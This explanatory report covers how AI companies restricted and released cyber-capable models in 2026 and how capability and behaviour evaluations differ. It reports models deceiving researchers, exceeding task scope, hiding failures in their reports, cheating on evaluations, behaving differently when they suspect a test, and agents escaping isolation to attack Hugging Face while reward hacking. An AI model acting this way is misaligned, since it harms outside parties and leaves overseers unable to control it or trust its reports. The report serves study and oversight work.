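OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. It had written new safety and security requirements for the run and said they were in place. It continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

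#### The terms of release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, starting with a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme. Customers on four paid ChatGPT plans and developers who build on OpenAI's models were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). By 29 September, Astra was also running OpenAI's always-on personal agents, called "dots".

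Ordinary customers could use Astra for defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems, but at launch OpenAI blocked them from using it to create exploits. It gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work and planned to extend that access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The V8 test results reflect that fuller access, so they overstate what an ordinary customer could do with Astra.

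OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with some harmless work, including work unrelated to security. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be asked to review the action before the task continues. For developers who connect to Astra through their own software, the task stops.

The Critical rating did not determine whether every Astra model would be released. Later in September, OpenAI declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra, largely because of how that model behaved.

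### Gemini 4 Argon opens after 13 days

Google's hold was the shortest of the three and is the hardest to interpret. On 30 September 2026, Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 4 Argon, a model for coding, office work and cyber defence, and said it would be "rolling out soon". At first only vetted cybersecurity experts could use it. Hürriyet Daily News reported that Google had restricted access over safety concerns.

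Google already had a programme for this kind of access, the Fairwind Program, which gives governments and trusted partners early use of its strongest security models. Flynn (2026) introduced it on 2 September in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, with a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google DeepMind says in *Fairwind Program* that it restricts access because the models are dual-use and defenders should have time to prepare. It gave much the same reason for restricting Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July.

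Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses Argon under the company's own framework. It covers cyberattack, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google compared the model with its critical capability levels in each area and used outside testers for all the areas of misuse. It found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of that process with people still involved.

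Google also assessed Argon against its "tracked capability levels". Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* includes one for stealth and situational awareness, which covers whether a model could act unnoticed and understand its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested.

On 13 October Google released Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google's published rules have allowed the release of a model that reaches a critical capability level if its safety case is approved, so Argon did not have to be below every level. Google's protections for Argon include training, safeguards that run while the model answers, monitoring after launch and action against users' accounts. Google also tested how well the safeguards against cyberattacks and biological and chemical harm withstood attempts to bypass them.

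Argon remains on general sale. Subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans can use it in the Gemini app and in Search. Google at first charged developers $2 for every million tokens they sent to the model and $10 for every million it produced. It planned to double both prices after 30 November, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). Google also said on the day of release that it was adding hundreds of partners to the Fairwind Program.

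Argon's rollout fits a planned staged release better than an emergency hold, so there is reason to doubt that the model was "too capable for release". Companies often announce a product two weeks before they sell it, and *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here* (Oberoi, 2026) described the September announcement as a teaser. Google had said from the start that a wider release would come soon. But it gave the model to selected security experts first, which isn't how companies usually launch a consumer product.

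### Conditions on release, not bans

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| Restriction began | April 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Main evidence | Thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers | 100% on ExploitBench, and working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Tests against Google's critical capability levels |
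| Basis for the decision | A separate judgement that the policy did not require | The Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework | Safety concerns, and a head start for defenders |
| First outside users | Project Glasswing partners | Organisations in Daybreak Access | Vetted cybersecurity experts |
| Protections at wider release | Blocks on high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks | More reliable refusals, misuse filters and monitoring of the model's actions | Training, safeguards on answers, monitoring and account enforcement |
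| How the restriction ended | A new model in June, as Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for partners | Gradual release from 3 September, with advanced cyber features still limited | General release on 13 October |
| Time to wider release | About two months | 27 days to the start of release | 13 days |

None of these decisions permanently kept such abilities from customers. Even Anthropic, which did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the general public, publicly released a new model within about two months. OpenAI released Astra two days after giving it the highest rating in its framework. When a company judged a model too capable, it added protections and chose who could use the model first.

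OpenAI had found Astra unfit for public release without stronger safeguards. The word "Critical" can mislead because a reader might think OpenAI had found it unfit for release under any conditions.

The companies also used the wait for different purposes. OpenAI mainly used the time to build and test protections, and it was still disclosing flaws that Astra had found when it announced the coming release. Anthropic's partners had about two months to repair software before Fable 5 came out. Thirteen days would be very little time for such repairs, although Fairwind partners had had access to Google's earlier security model for 41 days when Argon became generally available.

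After the wider releases, Anthropic and OpenAI kept restricting the dangerous uses of their models. Security specialists in Project Glasswing could do things with Mythos 5 that Fable 5 customers could not, and OpenAI's selected testers could do things that its ordinary customers could not. The two holds therefore had a lasting effect, dividing users into groups with different access to much the same model.

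### Who gets the head start?

Giving access only to selected organisations tends to favour large companies. The Glasswing participants that DataNorth names are among the biggest firms in technology and finance, and already employ many security specialists. A small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used free software has less help finding flaws, and could gain more from a model that finds them.

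Early access can also be worth money. Several Glasswing participants sell security products or cloud computing, so a model that their smaller rivals can't use could help them win customers. AI companies also get access to their own models before anyone else. Google's Chrome team, for example, used Argon to finish months of work on the browser's code in weeks.

The conditions for joining can exclude small organisations even if the company wants to include them. Fairwind partners may give access only to their own teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (attacking their employer's systems to find weaknesses). This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but a clinic with one part-time computer technician has no such team. Price can also be a barrier. Mythos Preview cost Glasswing participants 12.5 times Argon's introductory price per token, although Anthropic's credits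 would have covered much of the early use.

Google replies that defenders need time. Flynn writes that early access gives them a "vital adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers can use the same abilities. If everyone got the model on the same day, an attacker would need to find only one flaw, while a defender would have to find it, fix it and get the fix to every user.

Flynn also argues for starting with the organisations that others depend on most. Google prioritised governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and the makers of widely used technology. Fixing a common operating system protects the small businesses that use it, whether or not they know about Fairwind.

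Google's reply is persuasive for the makers of shared software. If Microsoft or Apple repairs a flaw in an operating system, the benefit reaches far beyond the company. The reply is less persuasive for a bank that uses the model to repair its private systems, because most of the benefit goes to the bank and its customers. Size is therefore a poor test of who should come first. By Google's reasoning, a volunteer who maintains a program used in thousands of products should come ahead of most large companies.

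A repair also protects only those who install it, and small organisations often take longer to update their software. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, so a burst of repairs by large firms can briefly increase the danger to organisations that are slow to update.

The companies have taken some steps to spread the benefit more widely. Flynn counted more than 650 partners when Fairwind launched, and Google added hundreds more in October. Any Google Cloud customer can also use CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code, with publicly available models. Google's charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 clinics in the United States, which have given free security help to more than 1,250 hospitals, school districts and local utilities. Anthropic's $4 million for open-source security serves a similar purpose, though the usage credits it offered Glasswing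 participants were worth 25 times as much at list price.

According to Axios, OpenAI admitted that limiting Astra's cyber abilities would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work to fix security weaknesses. For example, a small company that finds a possible flaw may need a working exploit to prove that the flaw is serious, but ordinary customers could not get one from Astra at launch.

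The case for giving selected defenders a head start is strongest when it is temporary. They can use a few weeks or months to repair the flaws a new model can find. After that, restricting the model protects less, and the advantage to those with early access becomes harder to justify. But each stronger model can find flaws that the last one missed, so a company could always give a reason for another period of selected access. It could answer much of the objection to selected access by publishing its criteria for joining, reserving places for the maintainers of free software, and letting small organisations apply through a shared security team.

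## What is the difference between judging a model by its capabilities and by its behaviour?

Judging a model by its capabilities means assessing what it can do at its best, while judging it by its behaviour means assessing what it tends to do in use, known as its propensities. The two judgements can lead to opposite decisions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on 3 September 2026, even though the model met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattack. On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because that model was less honest about its actions and exceeded what users had authorised.

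OpenAI assessed both what GPT-6 Astra could do and how it tended to behave, and neither finding could be inferred from the other. The model was sometimes able to evade its monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also found that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break restrictions.

If a company used only one kind of judgement, it would release different models depending on which it chose:

| | The model behaves well | The model behaves badly |
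| --- | --- | --- |
| **Weak model** | Capabilities: release. Behaviour: release. | Capabilities: release. Behaviour: hold. |
| **Strong model** | Capabilities: hold until safeguards are ready. Behaviour: release. | Capabilities: hold until safeguards are ready. Behaviour: hold until retraining works. |

A weak, badly behaved model might claim to have run a test that it never ran. This would annoy its users, but the model couldn't do much damage, so a company that judged it only by its capabilities would release it. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was a strong model that behaved fairly well. A company that judged it only by its behaviour could have released it without any filter against hackers. That would have been a serious mistake, because a well-behaved model may still do what a criminal asks.

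The remedies differ too. A company can sometimes retrain a model to behave better, but it can't easily make a model less capable without also making it worse at the work customers pay for. It therefore leaves the capability in place and adds safeguards.

### An upper limit and a rate

Capability testers look for the best performance they can get, and one genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something. When unsure, they have reason to err on the high side. In some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted refusals as successes to get an upper limit on the model's ability, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra*, a critique of the model's system card. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, so testers who counted refusals as failures would mistake a cautious model for a weak one.

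Behaviour testers try to estimate how often a model does something wrong. They put it in a sample of situations, count the bad actions, and usually compare the result with an earlier model's. One bad action proves that the model sometimes behaves badly, but doesn't show how often. The measured rate also depends on the situations the testers choose, because a model that follows its instructions on easy tasks may look for a way around them when the task is impossible.

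A low rate can still produce a lot of incidents. Suppose a model takes one unauthorised action in every 10,000 tasks, and customers give it 10 million tasks a day. It will take about 1,000 unauthorised actions a day. If 99 per cent of those are trivial, that leaves ten a day that are not. The expected harm is roughly

harm per day = tasks per day × share of tasks with a bad action × average harm of a bad action

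Behaviour tests measure only the rate of bad actions. If the next model halves that rate to one in 20,000, but customers trust it with 40 million tasks a day, the number of bad actions doubles to 2,000 a day. The harm each one does depends largely on what the model can do and what it has access to. The UK government's AI Security Institute has warned that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the rate stays constant, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

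Rare failures are also expensive to measure. The arithmetic of failed attempts applies here too: to rule out a rate of *p* with 95 per cent confidence, testers need about 3/*p* clean tasks, with no bad action in any of them. They need many more to compare two models. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the rate has risen from *p*₁ to *p*₂, using the usual 5 per cent significance level, they need about this many tasks with each model:

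*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

If the new model's rate is double the old one's, this comes to about 24/*p*₁.

| Old model's rate of bad actions | Bad actions a day in 10 million tasks | Clean tasks needed to rule out that rate | Tasks needed with each model to detect a doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 300 | 2,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 240,000 |
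| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 300,000 | 2.4 million |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the tasks are independent and that the graders make no mistakes. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. By this formula, a sample of that size would reliably reveal a doubling only in failures that happen at least once in about 2,300 tasks. That is enough for everyday dishonesty about code, but not for the failures a company would most regret, which are hopefully much rarer.

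### How testers measure behaviour

After one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a very hard or unsolvable task and checks whether it oversteps its instructions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attacked an unauthorised target in 48 per cent of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

OpenAI tested Sol without its production safeguards, so customers would not have seen anything close to 48 per cent. OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Leaving them out of the test was still right, because the aim was to find out how the model itself behaves.

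The drop from 48 per cent to zero is too large to be chance unless the test was tiny. But if the test had only 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. OpenAI also built the test around a failure it knew about and wanted to eliminate, so the model may have improved more on this failure than on others nobody has thought to test.

OpenAI does look for other failures. The GPT-6 Astra system card covers whether the model respects warnings, how it deals with users when its search tool is broken, and whether it takes planted bait while stuck on a hard hacking problem. It also includes tests by the AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models.

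The AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how often models cheat in cybersecurity evaluations. It counts an action as cheating if it falls outside the scope AISI set for the task or if the rules explicitly prohibit it. Its testers did not prompt any model to cheat. A second AI model reads the full record of each attempt, including the reasoning, and labels individual actions. AISI adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked how many cases it missed by comparing its results with cheating that people had found by hand. Because the monitor misses some cases, AISI treats its rates as lower limits.

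Every frontier model in the study tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions in its reasoning and then took them anyway, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. This is worse than misunderstanding the rules, because clearer instructions would not have fixed it.

NIST, the US standards institute, searched the records of older tests for cheating and had people confirm each successful case. It warns against treating its figures as absolute claims about any model, since they depend on what its current tool detected. The records also came from benchmarks that used different sets of models and numbers of attempts. Ranking models by cheating rate is therefore of little use unless every model did the same tasks under the same monitor.

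NIST's work also shows how behaviour can distort a capability test. In what it calls solution contamination, an agent solves a task by finding information that would not be available in the real situation, which makes the model look more capable than it is. A model that underperforms on purpose causes the opposite error. A company that judges capabilities therefore has to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

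Some of the best evidence about models' behaviour comes from tests of their capabilities. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists real cases of agents misbehaving, 18 of which came from METR's own capability evaluations. In 25 of the incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived someone. In five, it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

A list of incidents can show how severe the bad actions were, but not how often they happen, because nobody knows how many tasks passed without incident. METR marked some incidents as approaching the severity that an agent would need to set up a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a copy of itself running outside its developer's control. But it judged that keeping such a copy running against a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond any ability the agents had shown. The agents' lack of ability limited the harm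 in those cases, and that limit will not last if models keep improving.

### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company expected a major improvement, especially in handling tasks without human help. The model was to run in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

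In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond the scope of its tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported its actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). The New York Times reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release because the model didn't meet its safety standards (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

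OpenAI made this decision because GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra. A capability threshold could not have led to it, because OpenAI had already put GPT-6 Astra on sale with a Critical rating for cyberattack, the highest in its framework. Even if GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable, it would have received the same rating and required the same kind of safeguards.

The two failings are worse together than apart. Suppose a model exceeds its authority in one task in 1,000 and conceals this from the user one time in ten. The user is then unaware of an unauthorised action in one task in 10,000. If both rates double, this happens four times as often. Such concealment is more serious in a model meant to work for long periods without help, because its own report may be the only part of the work that anyone reads.

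#### How high was the bar?

Jain's explanation implies that a new model should behave at least as well as the one it replaces. This standard is practical because OpenAI doesn't have to decide how many unauthorised actions are acceptable, which nobody has worked out, and users are no worse off than they were with the old model.

A relative standard is also only as reliable as the measurement of the earlier model. GPT-6 Astra scored zero in the scope test that OpenAI published at its launch. If OpenAI used the same test on GPT-6.1 Astra, the new model could only match that score or do worse, and a single extra failure might have been chance. OpenAI presumably had more evidence than that, given how its researchers described the model's deception.

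The opposite problem, which is more worrying over time, is that a new model can behave badly and still match its predecessor, if the predecessor behaved badly too. Small declines within the margin of error could also add up over several releases. OpenAI could guard against this by comparing every new model with one fixed earlier model as well as with the latest. Its High threshold for biology also uses a fixed baseline.

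Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews OpenAI's system cards from outside the company, worried more about how fast OpenAI could train models than about the standard. In *GPT-6 Astra*, he pointed out that GPT-6.1 already existed and that OpenAI could largely train such a model within a week. He argued that pauses in training will not mean much if a company can get a generation ahead that quickly. Similarly, a company loses little by cancelling a release if a replacement is a few weeks away. The value of cancelling depends on whether the replacement is really better or has only learned to do better in the tests.

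### What had changed by GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, 50 days after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Sol as a model for everyday work.

GPT-6.2 Astra was more dangerous than GPT-6.2 Sol by the capability measures. OpenAI called them its most capable released models for cybersecurity and rated both Critical in that area. Astra was the first model OpenAI had released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which Sol did not meet.

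The behavioural results were mixed. According to the summary of the system card discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those that measure long tasks with tools. But both were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the test for this kind of omission "Blocker Deception".

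The New Stack, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's own tests. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, objects that this figure means little without a baseline. Doubling a rate of one in 10,000 hardly matters to an individual programmer, but if the earlier rate was one in ten, the programmer can no longer rely on the model's summary of its work. Price also matters, because OpenAI charged a fifth less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra, so customers could afford longer sessions, which they supervise least.

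OpenAI cancelled one model partly because it reported its actions less honestly than GPT-6 Astra, then released another that was also less forthcoming than GPT-6 Astra in at least one respect. One reasonable explanation is that leaving an obstacle out of a report is less serious than actively deceiving a researcher. Another is that GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have recovered on staying within scope, at least on the tests that measure long tasks. OpenAI also disclosed the decline when it released the model, and strengthened its monitoring. But it evidently did not require a new model to do at least as well as GPT-6 Astra on every measure of honesty. It weighed several results against one another, and outsiders can't reconstruct how, even if they know the results.

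Early users did not find GPT-6.2 Astra especially well behaved. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it "seems pretty misaligned". He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and tends to go beyond what the user asked for. He also found it very good at producing work that an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user needs. Most of the feedback he collected was negative.

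These complaints come from people who chose to write about the model, so they can't show how often it misbehaves. They suggest that the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra had not entirely gone away. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with", a milder description of the problem than Mowshowitz's.

### When a model suspects a test

Models often suspect that they are being tested, so a good result may mean that a model behaves well in general or only when it thinks someone is checking. Transformer, an AI news publication, described GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated and raised the concern that it might be pretending in order to pass. OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra.

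The effect on a measured rate can be large. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 per cent of test situations and then never misbehaves, but otherwise takes an unauthorised action in one task in 1,000. The testers will measure

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000

If the model never suspects a test in real use, its true rate of unauthorised actions will be one in 1,000. A company that expected 1,000 of them a day would get 10,000. More testing would make the company's estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

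Nobody knows how closely any actual model fits this description. A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, and the cheating that AISI found took place in evaluations. Suspicion could also make a model look worse than it is, if it takes a forbidden action only because it believes the action has no real consequences. But for a company deciding on a release, results that make a model look better than it is are the greater danger.

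Testers can read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but they will miss any suspicion the model doesn't write down. Mowshowitz believes GPT-6 Astra often knew it was being tested without saying so, and thinks people should assume that later Astra models will always know unless OpenAI changes course. He concludes that an unchanged score for GPT-6.2 Astra would mean safety is getting worse if tests become more misleading with each model and people give the models harder tasks.

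That inference is plausible, but it holds only if the gap between tested and real behaviour is growing, and more frequent signs of suspicion don't prove that. His stronger, narrower complaint is that OpenAI draws conclusions in its GPT-6 Astra system card that its evidence can't support, including about whether the model can hide reasoning inside ordinary text. OpenAI had seen no evidence of such hidden reasoning, but successfully hidden reasoning would leave little evidence. OpenAI accepts in the card's change log that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and lists awareness of evaluations among the limits of its results.

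If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a company can compensate by looking at its behaviour in real use, such as the company's own staff working with it before release. A model that suspects a test in real use is usually mistaken.

### Which judgement should count for more?

Capability limits don't depend on a model behaving well, which is the main advantage of arguing that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm. They can also take effect before anything has gone wrong, whereas testers can't reliably count a rare kind of misconduct until the model has misbehaved several times.

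Companies also can't measure some failures by sampling a model's behaviour. Sampling works for estimating how often a model misreports its test results, because this happens often and each case is minor. It doesn't work for estimating how often a model would sabotage a power grid, because the acceptable number is zero and testers would need to rule out a rate far below any in the table above.

A capability limit becomes less useful once every leading model is past it. By November 2026, OpenAI had given its Critical rating for cyberattack to GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and even its everyday model, GPT-6.2 Sol. A ban on releasing models with that rating would have blocked all three. OpenAI releases them with safeguards instead, so the rating no longer helps it decide which models to release. It decided not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour.

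Limits based on behaviour are fairer to developers who make their models more reliable. A rule based on capability treats a reliable model and a deceitful one alike if they are equally capable. Behaviour is also closer to what most customers care about. A programmer is more likely to be harmed by an agent that deletes the wrong files and conceals it than by one that someone could misuse to attack a browser.

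The two judgements work best together when a company uses a model's capabilities to decide how much evidence of good behaviour it needs. Suppose a new model's greater skill and wider access make each bad action ten times as harmful on average. To keep expected harm the same, the company needs the rate of bad actions to fall to a tenth, and it needs ten times as many tasks without a bad action to show that the rate has fallen that far. If 3,000 such tasks had been enough before, it would now need 30,000, all of them tasks in which the model had no particular reason to suspect a test.

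If anything, companies seem to be moving the other way, because tests get harder to build as models improve and releases come closer together. OpenAI had less than a month between GPT-6 Astra and the decision on its successor, but to its credit, the company used some of that time to examine the successor's behaviour and found that it was worse.

### Misuse by people and misconduct by the model

Someone who wants to cause harm can misuse a model's skills, or the model can misbehave by doing something nobody asked for. Good behaviour protects against misuse and misbehaviour in different ways, and a model can be excellent at preventing one and poor at preventing the other.

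Obedience is the clearest example. A model that never exceeds what its user has authorised is safe for an honest user, but it is also very useful to a criminal, who will authorise the attack. GPT-6 Astra's score of zero in the scope test is therefore no evidence that it would refuse to help a criminal. The company has to test refusals separately.

Even the same failure rate means different things in the two cases. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one out of every 10,000 attempts to get it. Ordinary users would almost never come across this, but an attacker who automates 10,000 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Because the attacker is looking for the failure, the company has to judge the model by its worst answers. Nobody is looking for ordinary misconduct, so the average rate of misconduct across normal use, multiplied by the number of tasks, is a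 fair guide to the harm. This doesn't hold for a scheming model, which would save its misconduct for when supervision was weakest, so a company that can't rule out scheming has to think about its own model much as it thinks about an attacker.

The safeguards differ for the same reason. Checking users' identities keeps out many criminals, which is why limited release made sense for models that were good at finding software flaws. It does little about misconduct by the model itself. A bank's security team can pass every check and still receive an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and the team will probably have given that agent access to more sensitive systems than an ordinary customer would. The useful measures against this danger are narrow permissions, a monitor that can stop the agent, and retraining.

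Each kind of safeguard also has its own drawback. If a company makes its model refuse more cyberattack requests, it turns away some defenders doing legitimate work. If it trains the model to stay strictly within its instructions, users have to answer more questions. Owen cites an example from Theo Browne, a software developer who tried GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Browne asked it to build a new level for a video game. Two hours in, the model stopped to ask which of two cryptically named video files a reviewer should write to, a question Browne could not have answered.

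OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 show why a single score for "behaviour" would be misleading. Both models performed about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests, but OpenAI found that they were easier to talk out of refusing requests. It adjusted what they would refuse in high-risk areas before release, which Mowshowitz judged only a partial solution. Testing only for misconduct would have missed the weaker refusals, just as testing only for misuse would miss a model's failure to mention obstacles in its reports.

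## Does withholding a model from the public remove the risk?

Withholding a model removes only part of the risk. It keeps the model away from outsiders who would misuse it and from customers who would repeat its mistakes across millions of tasks. But the company usually keeps testing and using the model itself. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed training as well as releases.

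### What a hold leaves in place

Withholding a model from the public mainly helps prevent misuse, because criminals who can't reach the model can't keep rephrasing a request until its filters fail. This protection depends on the company's security. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters, account checks or monitoring, and the company could never withdraw it.

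A hold also reduces the number of tasks in which the model can misbehave. Suppose customers would give a model 10 million tasks a day, while staff give it 100,000. If it misbehaves equally often for both groups, the hold cuts bad actions to about a hundredth. But staff may let the model work on source code and internal infrastructure. If a bad action there did 100 times as much harm on average, staff use would cause as much harm as customer use, and the hold would only halve the total harm.

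| Risk | Effect of a release hold | What else would reduce it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse by outsiders | Removes most of it, unless someone steals the model | Better security for the weights |
| Errors multiplied across many users | Removes it | Nothing more, while the hold lasts |
| Theft of the model | Little or none | Better security, or not training the model yet |
| Harm during testing | None | Isolated test systems and constant monitoring |
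| Errors and misuse by staff | None | Narrow permissions, logs and review of risky actions |
| Faster AI research | None, and it may get worse if computers meant for customers go to research | Limits on using the model to build its successor |

The last of these risks grows with each model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Progress hasn't necessarily sped up by the same factor, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was closer to a doubling. But withholding a model from the public does not slow this work. Anthropic's staff were using the unreleased Model 2 heavily in the summer of 2026, after a much shorter review than a released model would get.

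The companies' rules are also less extensive for models they don't release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to sufficiently reduce a model's risks during development, regardless of release plans, only once the model reaches the Critical level. The framework OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties applies to internal models only in some cases, and in those cases it addresses the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

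### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flawed software, with reduced safeguards so that it could see the full extent of their abilities. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the models were trying to steal the answers to the test.

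Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew who was behind the attack. Observers told Booth it was the first real case of a loss of control that researchers had long worried about. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

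Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, had collaborated on a message board to cheat on their task, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Jackson and Ford (2026) point out in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice. One of its teams had already seen an agent using a message board in late May. Jackson and Ford considered the limits of the investigation even more alarming than its findings.

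Withholding the models from the public could not have prevented any of this, because OpenAI had not released them and the test itself created the danger. To find out whether a model is too capable to release, testers have to draw out its best performance, often with its safeguards off. A company therefore runs some of its most dangerous experiments before it knows what the model can do or has decided whether to release it.

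Tighter security around the tests would help, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Part of the problem was how the models had learned to behave. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the testers did not intend, and hard tasks that gave the models no safe way to give up. A model trained to accept failure would have had less reason to look for the answers elsewhere.

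### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models (Mills, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). According to the article, these models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and staff found them difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

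Mills relied on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions, some inside the companies and some outside, and quoted them anonymously. That is a lot of sources for a news story, but they can't show what share of the staff agree, especially as worried employees are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. Readers also can't check what the models did in the tests.

Some of the sources' concerns fit what the companies have said publicly. The sources said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the monitors. OpenAI had already disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning. Anthropic's head of alignment had posted in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. These statements make the sources' concerns credible, but they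 don't establish that any particular model is impossible to release.

Neither company denied that employees had these doubts. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and cited a delay in training a recent model.

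Anthropic's reply is right that withholding a model has limits. Keeping it inside the company would prevent most criminal misuse, but the employees were mainly worried that people can't control the model, and staff who use it every day face that problem first.

### OpenAI stops training

A company that wants to prevent harm before release has to intervene while it is still building the model. OpenAI explained its two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August 2026 by saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable (quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* links the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cyberattack.

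OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, have people attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while staff trained smaller models to gather evidence about how the large one might behave. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also shifted resources towards safety.

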